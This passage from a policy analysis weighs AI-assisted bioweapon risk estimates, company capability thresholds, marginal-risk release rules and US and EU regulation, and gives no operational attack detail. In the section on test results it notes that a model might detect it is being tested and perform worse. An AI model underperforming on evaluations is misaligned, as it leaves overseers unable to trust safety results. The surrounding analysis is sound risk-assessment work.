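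It is also possible to work out how much each input contributes to the overall uncertainty. Suppose the inputs are independent and lognormal, and the 90% interval for input $i$ runs from $a_i$ to $b_i$. The 90% interval for their product then spans a factor of

$$\exp\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \left(\ln (b_i/a_i)\right)^2}$$

For attacks by PhD biologists, Righetti's range spans a factor of 100 for the share who would try, 4 for the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and 100 for deaths per epidemic. The first row below combines all three ranges, and the other rows show the effect of knowing one input exactly:

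| Input known exactly | Factor spanned by the combined 90% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 780 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 670 |
| Share who would try | 120 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 120 |

Research on whether a release would cause an epidemic would therefore hardly narrow the estimate, even though Righetti rates the existing evidence on it as low. Better information about motive would narrow it a great deal. Research couldn't remove all of the range in deaths, although information about deaths appears as valuable as information about motive in the table, because some epidemics would be much deadlier than others even if analysts understood them perfectly.

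These results depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If the chance of an epidemic after a release could be anywhere from 1% to 80%, this parameter would matter much more than the table suggests. Changing the inputs also can't reveal a missing parameter, such as repeat attacks. To find such an omission, someone has to think of a scenario the model leaves out.

### Written scenarios and insurers

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to find such scenarios. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe that has not happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. A coordinating agency combines these estimates with those for earlier scenarios and with any real events, publishes the results, and commissions a new scenario.

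The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. Each new scenario moves an event from unimagined to imagined. The aim is to avoid assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen. The scenario writers and underwriters work independently, which should stop the people who invented a scenario from also deciding how likely it is.

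The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program offers a partial precedent. It has given insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack on a particular city and asked how much they would lose, but it doesn't ask how likely the attack is. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost, but they have no claims data on AI-assisted biological attacks, so they may have no advantage in estimating how often these would occur.

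Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written, even though a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one. According to the paper, structured scenarios should restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. Careful underwriters might well notice how many things have to go right for the attacker. But the agency would still have to add up many similar scenarios without counting any twice.

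Publishing scenarios for biological attacks poses a further difficulty, because a scenario detailed enough for an underwriter to assess might also be useful to an attacker. The agency could keep such scenarios confidential, but then outsiders could not check the estimates.

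## How do companies and governments use the estimates?

Developers and legislators have to act long before anyone can validate an estimate of deaths, and most rely on thresholds. Companies name capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and legislators set an amount of harm that developers must try to prevent. These thresholds rarely include a probability of attack, but each contains at least part of a threat model because it specifies who the attacker is, what they would make, or how much harm counts.

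Many of the company thresholds stem from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Raman and colleagues report that 16 AI companies promised at the summit to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. A capability is easier to test than a level of risk, but choosing a capability threshold still involves a judgement, stated or not, about how much risk is acceptable.

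### The threat models inside company thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. The table uses the wording they quote for OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect the same month. Anthropic's system cards call its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

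| Threshold | Attacker | Agent | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Known | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Known | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
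| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or the AI model working without human help | Novel, in the expert's case | "Highly dangerous", in the expert's case | Not stated |
| DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |

Anterola and colleagues find that CB-1, High and DeepMind's threshold mean roughly the same thing, but the differences could matter. In Righetti's model, STEM graduates are 10 times as likely as people without a science degree to succeed in the laboratory unaided. An AI system that helped only the graduates would cross CB-1, but it might not cross High if OpenAI doesn't count graduates as novices. DeepMind defines attackers by their resources, so its threshold could cover a trained biologist with little money, who is not a novice.

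CB-2 and Critical both concern more capable attackers and novel agents, and DeepMind has published no equivalent. As of July, OpenAI's published evaluations had no specific tests for Critical.

Only CB-2 compares the harm with a known event, COVID-19. With the range of deaths in Righetti's main model, fewer than 2% of epidemics would kill as many people as COVID-19 did, and they would account for about a quarter of expected deaths. On these figures, a company that watched only for CB-2 would miss most of the expected harm from known agents, because that harm comes from smaller epidemics. With the wider range he uses when AI also helps discover viruses, about 19% of epidemics would be as deadly as COVID-19.

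### Significant help without crossing CB-2

Under Anthropic's policy until May 2026, a model crossed the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, cause far more damage than COVID-19. In the April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" gave such help if this wording was taken at face value, but concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic called this a very literal reading that didn't match the risks its policy focuses on, and that it expected to change the wording.

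It did so the following month. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic (2026) says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous report.

An AI system meets the current threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. This means that a well-resourced team using the system could do all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

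A model can be very useful to such a team without crossing the CB-2 threshold. Suppose a team would succeed 2% of the time on its own, 6% of the time with the model and 30% of the time with a leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance of success, which most people would call significant uplift, but it clearly doesn't replace the specialist. Over ten attempts, the model would add 0.4 expected successes.

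Anthropic can be criticized for rewriting a threshold after conceding that its models met the literal wording. But "significantly help" was vague enough that fairly modest help might have qualified, and Anthropic had already said a change was likely. The new text is also stricter in one respect, because it covers harm comparable to COVID-19, while the old text covered only harm far beyond it. The more serious problem is the wide gap between helping a team a lot and replacing a specialist, because a model anywhere in that gap could add considerable risk.

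### What has led companies to act

As a precaution, Anthropic declared CB-1 provisionally crossed when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached CBRN uplift level 1.

According to Anterola and colleagues, these decisions depended on test results and on whether a company could rule out a capability. They do not mention estimates of deaths, such as Righetti's, as a factor.

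Some of the test results are fairly weak evidence. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on written protocols by 1.82. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so all of these differences between models could be noise. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform worse.

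Even a precise ratio of scores would be hard to interpret. A protocol that improves from 30 points to 60 might still contain an error that guarantees failure, in which case its chance of success is zero at both scores.

When a model crosses CB-1, Anthropic has to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls, and measures against theft of the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to these protections whatever its competitors do.

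More recently, Anthropic also applied tighter rules to a wider range of biology questions because it found that its newer models were more capable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes the company's report on eight months of misuse. Anthropic said that older models, including Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models could handle far more complex scientific work.

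Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it might help people with basic training, but considered it too weak to help skilled people. These assessments are consistent because they use different threat models.

The biological cases in the misuse report don't fit the lone-amateur model either. In one case from May, a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The company couldn't always tell weapons research from medical research, and it chose to block such work without waiting to be certain. So a developer can see some activity that public records of attacks miss. But if nobody can establish what the users intended, counting all these cases as attempts could overstate $N$, and leaving them all out could understate it.

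Estimates also depend on whether the safeguards are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August risk report and downgraded its February verdict because of it, although what the AI could do had not changed.

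### The missing risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the largest risk an organisation is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

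SaferAI's overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better with methods already in use. However, one of the assessment's authors had helped write the framework used for grading, and the assessment measured whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The assessment also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

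With a numerical limit on added risk, a developer could use the estimates to work out how effective its safeguards must be. Suppose it will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic. In Righetti's AI scenario, that chance rises by 0.85 points on his central estimates, so safeguards would have to remove about 88% of the added risk. The 90% reduction that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected from two safeguards would just be enough. If the chance with AI were 13%, the top of Righetti's interval, safeguards would have to remove about 99% of the added risk. The developer would also have to decide whether the limit applied to one model, one company or the whole industry, because ten companies that each added 0.1 points would together add a full point.

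Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that does not use $N$ or $h$. Experts would estimate how much AI improves success at each stage of the risk chain, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the relative uplift in $P$ exceeded a set value, for example 2, in at least 10% of the simulations. The improvement would have to come from the physical and practical stages that hold attackers back, because AI already scores near the maximum on some tests of planning.

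Active Site's laboratory trial gives a rough idea of how such a rule would work, although it covered only part of the chain. Its pooled estimate of uplift for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, which is above the threshold. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 and the 90th percentile is just under 2, which is below the threshold. The trial's mid-2025 models had no detectable effect on its main outcome, but whether they exceeded the threshold would have depended on which estimate the assessors used.

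The result also depends on the size of the trial. With four times as many participants and the same central estimate, the 90th percentile for a typical task would fall to about 1.7. Because uncertainty would count against developers, the rule would give them a good reason to pay for larger trials.

Nobody can apply the rule yet. Anterola and colleagues found no test that was hard enough to distinguish between the best models, accepted across companies, and relevant to the whole chain. Experts also have not produced the stage-by-stage estimates that the simulation would require.

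### Marginal risk as a release rule

Reflection AI used a different kind of rule for Beam, based on marginal risk relative to comparable open-weight models. It rates a model's biological risk as "Limited" if, compared with those models, the model neither materially shifts the balance between attack and defence nor materially expands the threats. Reflection AI gave Beam this rating after comparing it with 12 other open models and running the small trial against Kimi K3.

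A model's estimated uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. On a test of practical knowledge about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam had the highest score of the 13 models, at 61%. The next four were all within one percentage point, so on this measure Beam added very little beyond what other models could do. But a score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert on questions from the same test, and every model did so. Beam's score might therefore count as a serious capability when compared with a world without AI.

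The main objection to a marginal rule is that small increases add up. Suppose the rule allows each new model to raise the annual risk of an epidemic by 5% relative to the models already available. After 39 such releases, that risk would have risen from 0.15% to 1.0%, the same increase as in Righetti's AI scenario, and no developer would have broken the rule. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so each such release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. In its assessment, SaferAI warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let industry standards weaken over time.

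A new model can also add risk without being better than the old ones. If two models each solve half of an attacker's problems, and their failures are independent, an attacker who can recognise a correct answer will solve 75% of the problems by using both. Comparing the models' average scores wouldn't detect this.

Developers reply that a company can't remove a risk that other companies have already created. If an equally capable model is free to download, they argue, keeping a new one private prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of releasing it. Reflection AI adds that open models let outside researchers find vulnerabilities. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

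This reply is persuasive for a company whose model matches what people can already use, but much weaker for the first company to release a more capable model, because that release becomes the baseline that later companies will cite. It also leaves nobody responsible for the combined risk from all the releases.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021 or Anthropic's AI models of 2023, would show how much risk has increased since then. But a new model can look very dangerous against that baseline even if withholding it would change almost nothing. A developer can report both figures, using marginal risk to decide whether to release a particular model and total risk to judge whether the industry needs common rules.

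Anthropic's policy has moved some way in this direction. An earlier version committed the company to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, without unconditionally committing the company to follow those recommendations. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, Zvi describes the new risk reports as an attempt to be candid about absolute risk even where marginal risk is small. He also doubts that the policy binds Anthropic to much, because the company can change it at any time.

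### Harm thresholds in US law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act.

A legal threshold for harm from a single incident can't be compared directly with expected annual harm. At the value per life Righetti uses to estimate an extra $100 billion in expected harm a year, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $20 trillion. Each event in his model is therefore far above the legal threshold, even though most years have none.

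The legal threshold is also far below the harm the companies have in mind. Anterola and colleagues warn that a safety standard set at the scale of COVID-19 would miss attacks the law already covers. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy explicitly doesn't adopt the definition in SB 53, and the company deals with the law's requirements in separate documents.

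Converting Righetti's estimate to the legal threshold of 50 deaths would require another model. If the power law for epidemic deaths held down to 50, events with more than 50 deaths would be about 27 times as common as events with more than 10,000, and his baseline of 0.15% a year would become about 4%. Under his lognormal distribution, the baseline would hardly change. Neither figure would include attacks with agents that don't spread between people, which might well be the most common way to cause 50 deaths.

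California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. According to SaferAI's assessment, the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, so a company may be easier to hold to account if its thresholds are precise. That would give companies an incentive to keep their thresholds vague, which is unfortunate when so few have stated a risk tolerance.

### European rules and biological models

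The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to have a safety framework that meets specified criteria and to assess risks including CBRN. The methods for biology are still being developed. Anterola and colleagues report that a consortium led by FAR.AI is working on CBRN evaluation for the Act, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

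Because these duties apply only to general-purpose models, they cover chatbots much better than tools built for biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The Act describes general-purpose models as showing "significant generality" but doesn't define the phrase. One of its recitals suggests that models with at least a billion parameters qualify, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But in its guidelines, the European Commission expects a general-purpose model to generate language, which ESM3 doesn't do.

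The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training fell below the automatic threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. The criteria for this decision mention biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had biological models in mind. But the model must first count as general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 currently escapes meaningful regulation under the Act.

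Their case may be weaker for the version anyone can download, which worries them most. They give its training compute as about $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the guidelines' indicative minimum of $10^{23}$. But a common approximation, six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, gives about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ for this version's 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units of data. Unless its developer trained on the data at least 15 times, this version would fall short of the guidelines on compute as well as on language.

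It is also unclear how much risk the legal gap leaves. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, but they call this subjective and don't estimate the size of the effect. Peppin and colleagues found little evidence that such tools add to real-world risk. The gap matters much more in threat models that focus on capable actors with specialised tools than in those that focus on novices with chatbots.

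### Defences for different attackers

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August that argues for combining several defences, mainly because different types of attacker call for different ones. Cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so against them RAND puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught.

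The strategy has nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models, and one expands screening of biological products and the customers who order them. Three are meant to deter attackers by providing early warning, identifying those responsible and responding quickly to outbreaks. The other two are to monitor the use of AI models and to share warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

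These measures affect different parts of $N \times P \times h$. Access restrictions and order screening mainly lower $P$, and identifying attackers lowers $N$ if it deters people. A fast response lowers $h$ whether or not it deters anyone, so it is useful even if analysts are wrong about who the attackers are. RAND also warns that several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

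Steph Guerra, the lead author, says that AI is lowering the "technical, operational and motivational barriers" to biological attacks. The trials best support the claim about technical barriers, and none measured motivation.

The strategy doesn't depend on a particular probability of attack, and RAND's Sella Nevo describes it as "robust across a range of future possibilities". Estimates would still matter to a government that couldn't afford all nine measures at once. In Righetti's AI scenario, people without PhDs make more than 80% of the capable attempts, which favours restricting access and screening orders. But if an epidemic started by a PhD killed 100 times as many people as one started by anybody else, PhDs would account for about 95% of expected deaths. That would make the case for detection and deterrence much stronger, even with the same number and type of attempts.
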